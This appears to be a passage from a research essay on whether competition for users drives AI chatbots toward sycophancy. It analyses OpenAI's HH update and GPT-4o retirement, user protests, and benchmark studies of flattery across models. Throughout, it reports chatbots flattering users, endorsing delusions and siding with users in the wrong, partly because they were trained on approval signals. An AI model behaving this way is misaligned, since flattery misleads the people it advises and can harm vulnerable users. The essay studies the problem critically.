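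Others on the same forum wanted the affirmation to continue. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed serious concerns. Complaints about flattery are therefore a poor guide to what users as a whole want. The near tie doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are evenly split, though, because a program made the estimates by matching words against lists, and people who post about flattery aren't typical users. Some who defended the affirmation were coping with trauma or isolation, and one, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o. Users of that model protested when OpenAI withdrew it.

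*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice, reports the same division. Some participants disliked a chatbot that was "too pro-me", and one worried that it would never make people question their own behaviour. Others valued the affirmation, often because they had no comparable support from people around them. A transgender participant who had met hostility even within the LGBTQ+ community may not have had a wise and candid friend to turn to instead of a flattering chatbot. Some of what these participants valued may not have been sycophancy, since a chatbot can respect someone's identity without approving of everything they do.

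### The comparison that a reform needs

Subject matter is one of several differences that could explain why people favoured the affirming chatbot in Ibrahim's experiment but showed no wish for extra flattery in Conlon and Schwardmann's. A person describing a troubled relationship may want to feel understood, while someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when the topic touches people's identity or self-image.

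Ibrahim's participants only stated a preference, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's knew that their answer might decide which chatbot they got. That incentive probably did not produce Conlon and Schwardmann's result. The researchers carried out the choices for only 1% of participants, so the incentive to answer carefully was small. Participants' ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, which had no incentive attached, also agreed with their choices.

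The form of the question may have mattered more. Ibrahim's participants had tried all three chatbots on the same problem, so they could compare them directly. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose between the chatbot they had just used and an unspecified different one. Anyone who was reasonably content had little reason to switch, which would make a preference for either version harder to detect.

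The studies differ most in what the researchers compared. Conlon and Schwardmann started from a chatbot that flattered about as much as those already on the market and asked whether people wanted more flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with two that affirmed users less than GPT-4o does by default. People could easily prefer today's level of flattery to neutrality without wanting more of it.

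Conlon and Schwardmann similarly say that their results don't show that people dislike sycophancy as such, and that companies may already have found the level users like best. If so, a company would gain nothing by flattering users more than its rivals do, and a race to ever greater flattery would be less of a worry. But a reform would lower flattery below the current level, and they didn't test a chatbot that flattered users less than current ones do.

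A simple calculation shows how much this gap in the evidence matters. Suppose that the share of people who would choose a chatbot again falls with the square of its distance from the amount of flattery users like best. Measure flattery by the share of the chatbot's considerations that support the user. The economists' ordinary chatbot stood at 62%, and raising that to 77% cost 1.5 percentage points of repeat choices. Now suppose that a reform brings the share down to an even 50%:

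| Share of supporting considerations that users like best | Effect of the reform on repeat choices |
|---|---|
| 50% | gain of 0.4 points |
| 62% | loss of 0.9 points |
| 68% | loss of 8.6 points |

All three cases fit the 1.5-point drop equally well. The curve is invented, and an even balance of arguments isn't always the best advice, since sometimes the user is mostly right. But the cases would affect a developer very differently. Participants asked for GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often than GPT-4o, so a developer could more than make up a 0.9-point loss by improving its model. An 8.6-point loss would exceed that 5.6-point gain and put the developer under strong pressure to abandon the reform.

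For personal problems, Ibrahim's result makes the first case less likely, because participants preferred affirmation to an even-handed chatbot. We can't infer from it how steeply appeal falls, since none of the three chatbots was ordinary. Cheng and colleagues' approving chatbot was about as sycophantic as commercial products, but they compared it with one that condemned everyone, which no sensible reform would produce.

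The relevant comparison is between today's chatbots and one that is just as warm but sides with users less often when they are in the wrong. Users would face this choice if one company reformed its training and its rivals didn't, or if every company reformed and one later went back. The reformed chatbot could lose very few users if people barely noticed the change, as Cheng and colleagues' evidence on perceived objectivity suggests they might, but it could lose many if people felt less understood without knowing why.

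### Evidence on actual switching

The field evidence is much more limited than the experimental evidence. Noshin and colleagues report that persistent sycophancy led many of the forum's users to look for less flattering alternatives, and that some moved to competing systems, but they give no counts. The user who had tested ChatGPT with weak business ideas reported switching to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and was pleasantly surprised when it called an offensive joke rude. That user also reported setting ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, so someone who announces a switch may not leave for good.

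These reports show that flattery can drive users away, which simple versions of the argument that sycophancy will return leave out. They can't show whether more people leave over flattery than over bluntness. People who leave over flattery have a complaint to post and will find plenty of sympathy on this forum, while those put off by bluntness may never identify it as the reason and may just start talking more to another chatbot.

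Records of real conversations provide some evidence in the other direction. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions that develop in conversations with chatbots, describes research by Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusions or told him that his ideas had grand significance. The endorsement may have kept people talking, but someone absorbed in a delusion is also likely to write more and to draw more endorsement from the chatbot. A long conversation also doesn't show whether the user would otherwise have left for another provider, and people with delusions are a poor guide to how the average user behaves.

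Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an analysis of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which indicates that users can push a chatbot towards validating them. A user who can do this has less need to switch chatbots, so a low rate of switching wouldn't prove that users are content with frank answers.

A company's own records show that a user stopped coming back, but usually not whether he went to a rival or why he left. To find out whether flattery affects which chatbot people choose, researchers would have to follow the same people across several companies' chatbots while one of those companies changed how much its chatbot flattered.

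## Do developers follow the users who return?

OpenAI has twice had to choose between a version of ChatGPT that users liked and one that flattered them less. Both times it gave users some of what they wanted, but it didn't decide based on usage alone. In April 2025 it released an update that had brought more people back each day in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5, gave the older model back to paying customers who protested, and retired it for good in February 2026.

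### The version that users came back to

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They trace the company's interest in return visits to early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial. His colleagues had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and some didn't see why it mattered how many people used it afterwards. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

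That month the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers trained many candidates in slightly different ways, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in an A/B test. A candidate that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

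Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that some expert testers sensed the model's behaviour was slightly off but worried more about its tone and style, and that sycophancy was not explicitly part of the hands-on testing. The accounts agree that OpenAI had no sycophancy test for new releases and that it launched HH because the people in the A/B test had liked it.

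OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The withdrawal of HH counts against the idea that developers simply do whatever raises retention. OpenAI dropped it even though it had raised return visits in the test, and a weekend of live use could hardly show whether that gain would last. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the company's most vocal users, who count no more than anyone else in an A/B test. A screenshot of a chatbot praising a soggy cereal café can damage a company's reputation among people who have never used the product.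 Flattery obvious enough to mock can do harm that retention doesn't measure, but a chatbot that quietly takes the user's side in a quarrel probably produces few such screenshots.

The withdrawal also left much of the problem in place. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Wanting to keep those gains is enough to explain why OpenAI kept a sycophantic version, whether or not users liked the flattery.

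### The reward and the release decision

HH's flattery came from training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest change in the weights can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If users' votes have a fifth of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. If they have two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.64. The flattering answer takes the lead once users' votes exceed a third of the weight, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer.

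Before April, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o largely on users' choices, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they preferred. Staff called the training method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method in later updates. Some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

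A user-independent reward would end both practices, but the company could still release whichever candidate brings the most people back.

HH doesn't show how much flattery such a choice would produce by itself, because training had already made HH sycophantic and OpenAI only failed to stop it at release. If none of the candidates had learned from users' approval, the most popular one might have been only slightly more flattering than the others, or popular because it was better at coding. The episode does show that OpenAI followed return visits over its own testers' judgement when the two conflicted, and reforming training alone would leave it free to do so again.

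In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. If the company keeps this promise, it will have dealt with the weakness that allowed HH to be released.

Another of OpenAI's promises is less reassuring. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the affair, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help where users tire of flattery or find out that they were given bad advice. But long-term satisfaction is still users' approval. The man who told his flatmate to take antibiotics may be as satisfied a year later as he was at the time, if he never learns what his flatmate thought of him.

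### A less flattering default

GPT-5 is the closest there has been to a trial of the reform. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's replies in typical user conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. This reward was user-independent, but it was presumably one of several, so the trial was partial at best.

On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a model trained against one sycophancy score tends to do well on similar scores even if it still flatters in ways they don't measure. But a drop of this size on real traffic is unlikely to be only an artefact, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries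 also describe GPT-5 as less validating and readier to push back against delusions.

GPT-5's router, a program that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each message, still learned from users' approval. OpenAI trained it continuously on several signals, including which responses users preferred and when they switched models by hand. A router trained this way could send more conversations to whichever model pleases users more, even if neither model learned from their approval. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened, and the router also learned from measured correctness.

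OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users at the same time. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, or within days, according to Lai.

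That week, OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default and sold access to GPT-4o rather than making GPT-5 more flattering. The reform stayed in place for most people, but subscribers who wanted GPT-4o's manner could use the old model instead.

Users who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whichever model the user had selected, as Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Turley confirmed later that month that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a conversation when the subject became emotional. This restricted GPT-4o in some of the conversations where its admirers valued it most, and they added the switching to their complaints.

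### What the protesters missed

If the protesters wanted GPT-4o back because it agreed with them, OpenAI's retreat supports the view that users will undo a reform. But if they missed a friendly tone or a tool they had learned to use well, the company could have satisfied them without restoring sycophancy.

Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or productivity, and 6% did both. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a "huge blow". Most posts (59%) fitted none of Lai's ten categories.

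Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, running from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to what OpenAI had done:

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
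| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help with work, study and other projects, and shared history | 11% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could count towards two reasons. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute. The average account contributed about ten posts, so the table describes committed campaigners better than ChatGPT's customers as a whole.

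The table has no separate row for agreement, but the first two rows may include it. Few people would write that they want a chatbot to tell them they are right. They would more likely write that it understood them or didn't judge them, as some of Lai's posters said of GPT-4o. Someone who writes this may have valued a kind tone, or never being told that a quarrel was partly their fault. One poster complained that GPT-5 kept "deflecting blame, ignoring user emotions", which could describe a cold manner or unwelcome disagreement.

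Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tried to measure the difference between the models. They wrote 14 emotional conversations, including one with a grieving user and one with a teenager who self-harms, and gave the same user messages to GPT-4o, an intermediate model and GPT-5-mini. Another language model scored 2,100 replies. Empathy averaged 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be chance. Crisis recognition improved from 8.41 to 9.20. In the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's crisis recognition score was only 3.6 while the teenager was first describing the problem, whereas GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

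I don't think Keeman and Keeman's data can support their conclusion that users mistook a more alert model for a less empathetic one. They didn't ask any users, and GPT-5-mini is not the model that most protesters were complaining about. They also instructed every model to be warm, which may have removed the difference in default manner that people had noticed. Their empathy score counted validation as well as attunement to feelings, so it can't separate kindness from agreement. Typical scores were 9 out of 10, which left little room to show that one model was warmer. The study does make it less likely that the newer models were incapable of warmth.

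Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but they were not clearly more likely to express grief. People might have objected to losing any familiar chatbot overnight, even a blunt one. Users complained when ChatGPT became more flattering in April and when it became less flattering in August, both times without warning, though these may have been different people.

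Few of the protesters talked about leaving. Lai found relatively few accounts of moving to another chatbot, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai attributes this to people seeing their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One user had named his chatbot Rui and said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", so a rival's product couldn't replace him. The posts suggest that OpenAI gave way to customers who stayed and complained, whereas the usual argument about competition assumes that developers respond to customers who leave. But OpenAI may have feared cancelled subscriptions, which wouldn't show up in these posts.

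Attachment and anger at the removal probably explain most of what people wrote, and lost work explains a smaller part. The chatbot's agreement with users may well have helped create the attachment, but we can't tell how much from these posts.

### Warmth and growth targets

In October 2025 OpenAI became stricter about some emotional conversations and friendlier in others. On 3 October it released an update to GPT-5 that was meant to recognise distress and point people towards real-world support. It developed the update with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65–80%. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", which Hill and Valentino-DeVries took to mean that ChatGPT could be a friend again.

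Customers could by then choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had promised several default personalities in April, when it argued that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* links the choice of personalities and the warmer tone in October to users who missed GPT-4o's friendliness. Both explanations can be true, since a company may adopt a sensible idea when customers demand it.

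In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who saw it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

A team could meet a target like that without flattery. If 40 of every 100 weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day, the target would be 42, and a faster model or better search might be enough to reach it. But Turley had linked the weak growth to how the safer model came across. A team given both that diagnosis and a numerical target has a reason to make the chatbot more pleasant, and meeting the target wouldn't show whether the chatbot had become kinder or more likely to agree with users.

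In December Altman went further and declared a "code red" over competition from Google in a memo to staff. According to the Journal reporters Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), he wanted staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Those signals include one-click feedback, which OpenAI can use in training in place of professional evaluations. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that training on such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman also asked in the memo for first place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes.

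I find this the most worrying evidence in either episode. At OpenAI, the people responsible for growth can also change the training, so users' choices can affect whether a reform lasts. Seven months after blaming thumbs-up data for a sycophantic model, the company's chief executive asked for more use of the same kind of data because he was worried about a competitor.

Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. User feedback does contain useful information, since a thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong or useless. A company with a working sycophancy test can also use such data more safely than OpenAI could in April 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, described the code red as a common way for a business to sharpen its focus. It is also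 unclear how far engineers followed the memo.

The code red also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans. Advertising would make return visits more valuable, because a subscriber pays the same fee however often he opens ChatGPT, while each visit from a user who sees advertisements can bring in money. The delay postponed that incentive but left in place the existing one, to keep subscribers from cancelling. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (April 2026) said that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the rate at which subscribers left remained a challenge. It also connected missed sales targets with Anthropic's gains in coding and business software, so some customers may have gone elsewhere for better code rather than a friendlier chatbot.

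### Retiring GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By Wu's count, the model had by then been available there for 641 days and the default for 451 of them. Posting under #Keep4o peaked around the retirement, well above its usual level, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It said their feedback had "directly shaped" two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a better personality, more support for creative ideas, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. With these improvements in place, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

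The 0.1% figure understates the old model's popularity because it is a share of all users, and since August only paying customers had been able to choose the model. If one user in twenty pays, for example, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose it. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o weekly and people who had given up on ChatGPT. Of the 800 million weekly users reported in late 2025, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people, many times the number of accounts that posted under the hashtag.

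Still, most of those who could have kept GPT-4o seem to have stopped using it within six months. If they had mainly wanted the most agreeable model, more of them would presumably have kept selecting it. Some may have switched because the newer models wrote better code and gave better answers, and others may have used them only because they were the default. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 may also have supplied whatever people had missed about GPT-4o.

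The last possibility matters most. If the successors were only warmer, OpenAI satisfied its customers without giving up the reform. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest this is possible, because a warm tone alone didn't make people more convinced that they were right. If the successors also took users' side more often, OpenAI retired a sycophantic model after building some of its sycophancy into the new ones. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include sycophancy scores for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. In it, the company promises fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses", which might mean less lecturing about harmless requests or less disagreement with users who deserve it.

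Lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to retire GPT-4o. By November 2025 the company faced five wrongful death suits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager, whose parents sued in August. A company facing such suits may drop a model even if it is popular. The decision also had support among OpenAI's staff. In a November post that Wu quotes and that has since been deleted by its author, a member of the technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon.

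Retiring the model therefore shows that protest alone can't always make OpenAI keep a product. It is weaker evidence that the company would give up many customers for the sake of frankness, because by February few customers were at stake and keeping the model carried legal risks.

### What the company says it wants

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In August 2025, it wrote that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a boyfriend instead of giving an answer. It also said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better ways to measure long-term usefulness.

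These measures interrupt sessions, so a company that wanted only longer sessions wouldn't adopt them. But they are compatible with wanting users to return the next day. A man can take every suggested break, come back the next morning and again be told that his flatmate was unreasonable.

OpenAI also had reason to be careful about heavy use. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it weakens the company's inference that people return often because the chatbot is useful to them, since some of the most frequent users were doing badly.

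### Other developers

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a set of research notes on companies' announcements, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. This self-reported, second-hand figure suggests that a developer can reduce sycophancy while competing for customers, at least in the short run.

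Anthropic may find it easier than OpenAI does to resist sycophancy that brings users back, because much of its business is in coding, where users soon notice bad advice. Many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users want to talk about their marriages, where bad advice may take longer to notice.

The inside accounts of 2025 don't cover decision-making at Google or xAI. Google appears in them mainly as the competitor that alarmed OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't describe how Google chooses among its models, or whether anyone there can stop a release that users like but testers find sycophantic. xAI doesn't appear in their investigation.

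Makers of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, depend more on users' attachment than makers of general assistants do. The developers of the *CharacterFlywheel* models openly chose versions for engagement. Even so, some companion companies have removed features that brought users back or barred some users altogether. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, removed erotic role-play in 2023, and Lai cites research in which users experienced the change as the death of their companion. Keeman and Keeman report that Character.ai banned everyone under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

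Neither change made the chatbots franker with the adults who stayed. A rule against sexual content or child users is also much clearer than a rule against siding with users who are in the wrong, and a regulator or court can more easily check whether a company has obeyed it. The legal pressure that led Character.ai to turn away children might therefore not lead a developer to make its chatbot less sycophantic toward adults.

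### Did OpenAI cater?

OpenAI catered to users when it released HH. Its rules already discouraged sycophancy and its testers had doubts, but it went ahead because users liked the model. The most extreme sycophancy lasted only a few days, but the milder GG stayed in use.

The events after August 2025 are harder to classify. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, which let customers choose between two of its models but did not change the default. The friendlier personalities and the warmth of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 catered to how people like to be spoken to, which is no more objectionable than a doctor learning to be gentle. This catering was harmful only if the models also became more willing to endorse bad behaviour or false beliefs. The December memo comes closest to a deliberate decision to relax the reform, but evidence of the chief executive's intentions doesn't show how the next models behaved.

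Two episodes at one company can't show how developers in general behave. Reporters investigated these cases because something had gone badly wrong. Outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it if OpenAI had also rejected a popular candidate model for flattering too much, or released a slightly sycophantic one without complaint. OpenAI was also the market leader, with more users to lose than a newcomer and a reputation that attracted lawsuits and press attention. A smaller company might face less scrutiny and take bigger risks, or it might win customers by being more frank than its competitors.

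The episodes also don't show how much a franker model affects return visits. No figure has been published for HH's advantage in return visits, so it could have been a fraction of a percentage point or large enough to worry an investor. OpenAI probably has better evidence from GPT-5. In its early A/B tests, sycophancy was about 70% lower than with GPT-4o, and OpenAI says such tests also record patterns of use. If it published how often people in each group came back, outsiders could see whether the less sycophantic model gained or lost return visits, though GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

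## Have chatbots as a group become more flattering?

If competition for users pushed developers strongly towards flattery, newer chatbots should flatter more than older ones. The broadest comparison so far shows at most a slow rise since 2024. But it doesn't account for how many people use each model, so it can't show whether users have moved to the more flattering ones.

### Sixty messages to 54 models

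Conlon and Schwardmann made this comparison alongside their experiment on economic decisions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. There were two messages for each of the experiment's thirty decisions, one for each way a person might be leaning. In one pair, the user has $3 and can send any of it to a stranger. The user is leaning towards sending a substantial amount in one message and little or nothing in the other.

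Every model got the same standing instructions, which asked for a friendly conversation and replies of about two sentences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each first reply as in the experiment, by the share of considerations that supported the user's leaning. Every decision appears with both leanings, so a model that raised the same points whichever way the user leaned would average 50%.

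All 54 models averaged more than 50%. In Claude's separate ratings, they also tended to agree with users and flatter them. However, 35 were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all 54 were less sycophantic than the version instructed to make people feel confident.

The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Average sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024. If there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 14% of the time (p = 0.136), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. At the estimated rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot.

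The ten-year figure is very uncertain. If the p-value comes from an ordinary test of the slope, the data are also compatible with a slight decline, or with a rise 2.3 times as fast, which would produce the same increase in a little over four years. The data are evidence against a rapid increase in flattery, but a slow one remains possible.

The scoring may also make the trend look flatter than it is. Claude found no considerations on either side in 24.4% of cases, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored each of these as 50%. At that rate, a model whose other replies averaged 70% would score about 65%. Claude's judgement seems less of a problem, because in a check on 160 of the experiment's conversations, it agreed with human assistants about whether a consideration was present 79% of the time, while the assistants agreed with each other 73% of the time.

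### What a nearly flat trend can hide

The economists accessed the models through the companies' developer interfaces and wrote the standing instructions themselves. A consumer product comes with the company's own instructions, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations or a personality setting.

Instructions can affect a chatbot's sycophancy more than the underlying model does. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight of Google's Gemini models from three generations on 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement. Another model scored the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). An instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than the difference between any two generations. A company could therefore make its consumer chatbot much more or less sycophantic without changing the underlying model. Conlon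 and Schwardmann collected replies from ChatGPT itself and found that they resembled those of their ordinary chatbot, but they checked only one product.

Their average also gives a model with a few thousand users the same weight as one with hundreds of millions. It therefore doesn't change when users move to a more agreeable chatbot, so it can reveal catering but not shopping.

Even as evidence about catering, a flat trend could have several explanations. Users may not care much about flattery, so developers gain little by adding it. Or developers may already have found the level users like best, as the economists suggest. In that case the pressure could be strong but would show only when a company tried to flatter less. Companies' efforts to reduce sycophancy may also have cancelled out a pressure to increase it. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported large reductions in 2025 on their own tests.

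Every model leans towards the user, but that doesn't prove market pressure is the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of freely downloadable models, from the base model through each later stage of training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, before any training on people's preferences. Base models largely didn't drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Companies use similar text and similar methods, so their models could share these habits even if nobody were competing for users.

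The comparison also predates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and covers only economic decisions. Chatbots could have become more willing to side with users in quarrels without giving more one-sided advice about savings.

### Differences between companies and generations

Sycophancy is widespread in personal advice too. Besides the Reddit quarrels, Cheng and colleagues gave their eleven models 3,027 general requests for advice, and the models endorsed users' actions 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also wrote 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful conduct, such as deceiving someone or behaving irresponsibly. On average, the models endorsed the conduct in 47% of the replies that took a position. These averages come from one group of models at one time, so they can't show a trend.

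Individual models can differ widely in sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) scored six models on posts about personal conflicts, varying how the user phrased a view and how firmly he held it. When the user stated his view plainly and with moderate conviction, Mistral scored 0.68, Meta's Llama 0.64 and Google's Gemma 0.42, while three Claude models scored about 0.2. But the gap depended on the wording. When the user put his view as a forceful command, Claude Opus scored 0.51, slightly above Gemma and just below Llama.

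Competition for users doesn't explain these differences well. People can download Llama and Gemma and run them themselves, so Meta and Google gain little directly when someone keeps using them. Anthropic sells subscriptions to Claude, so it has more reason to care whether users return, yet its models were usually less sycophantic. How carefully each company trained against sycophancy may matter more.

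Keough's results cover three generations of one company's models. Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. It then fell to about 2.0 for Gemini 3.0, a figure inferred from the overall average. Comparing only Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 would show little change, even though people using Gemini 2.5 got noticeably more flattery.

Keough collected the replies between late October 2025 and the start of January 2026. During those months, competition from Google led Sam Altman to declare his "code red" at OpenAI. Google had evidently become a serious rival while making its models less sycophantic, though better answers may have attracted its users.

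The Gemini results have some serious weaknesses. The main judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models tested and received the lowest score. DeepSeek V3, a judge from another company, gave largely the same verdicts. The human check is less reassuring, because the five raters were Keough, three members of his family and one other person he knew. The rise in Gemini 2.5 is large enough to take seriously, but small differences between the other two generations are not.

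### Votes as a measure of users' choices

Public leaderboards record which answers people prefer. The best-known one started as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, then Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled only A and B. He can continue the conversation before he votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which prevents their reputations from influencing it. The site also chooses which models appear, so a visitor can't keep returning to a favourite.

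The site scores chatbots using the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of scores that best accounts for all the votes together (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). Simply counting wins would favour chatbots that happened to face weak opponents. On the scale commonly used for such ratings, a chatbot with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Reward models use the same formula, apart from the scale, to learn from raters' choices. If voters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, agreeable chatbots will rank higher.

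LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, found in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the length and formatting of answers strongly affected the vote-based rankings. The group had wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

Arena later examined tone and emojis, using one of Google's models to classify tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. When the analysts adjusted for tone, emojis and style, xAI's Grok 3 fell in the rankings and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose.

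A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, but tone may not explain all of it. Arena points out that cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

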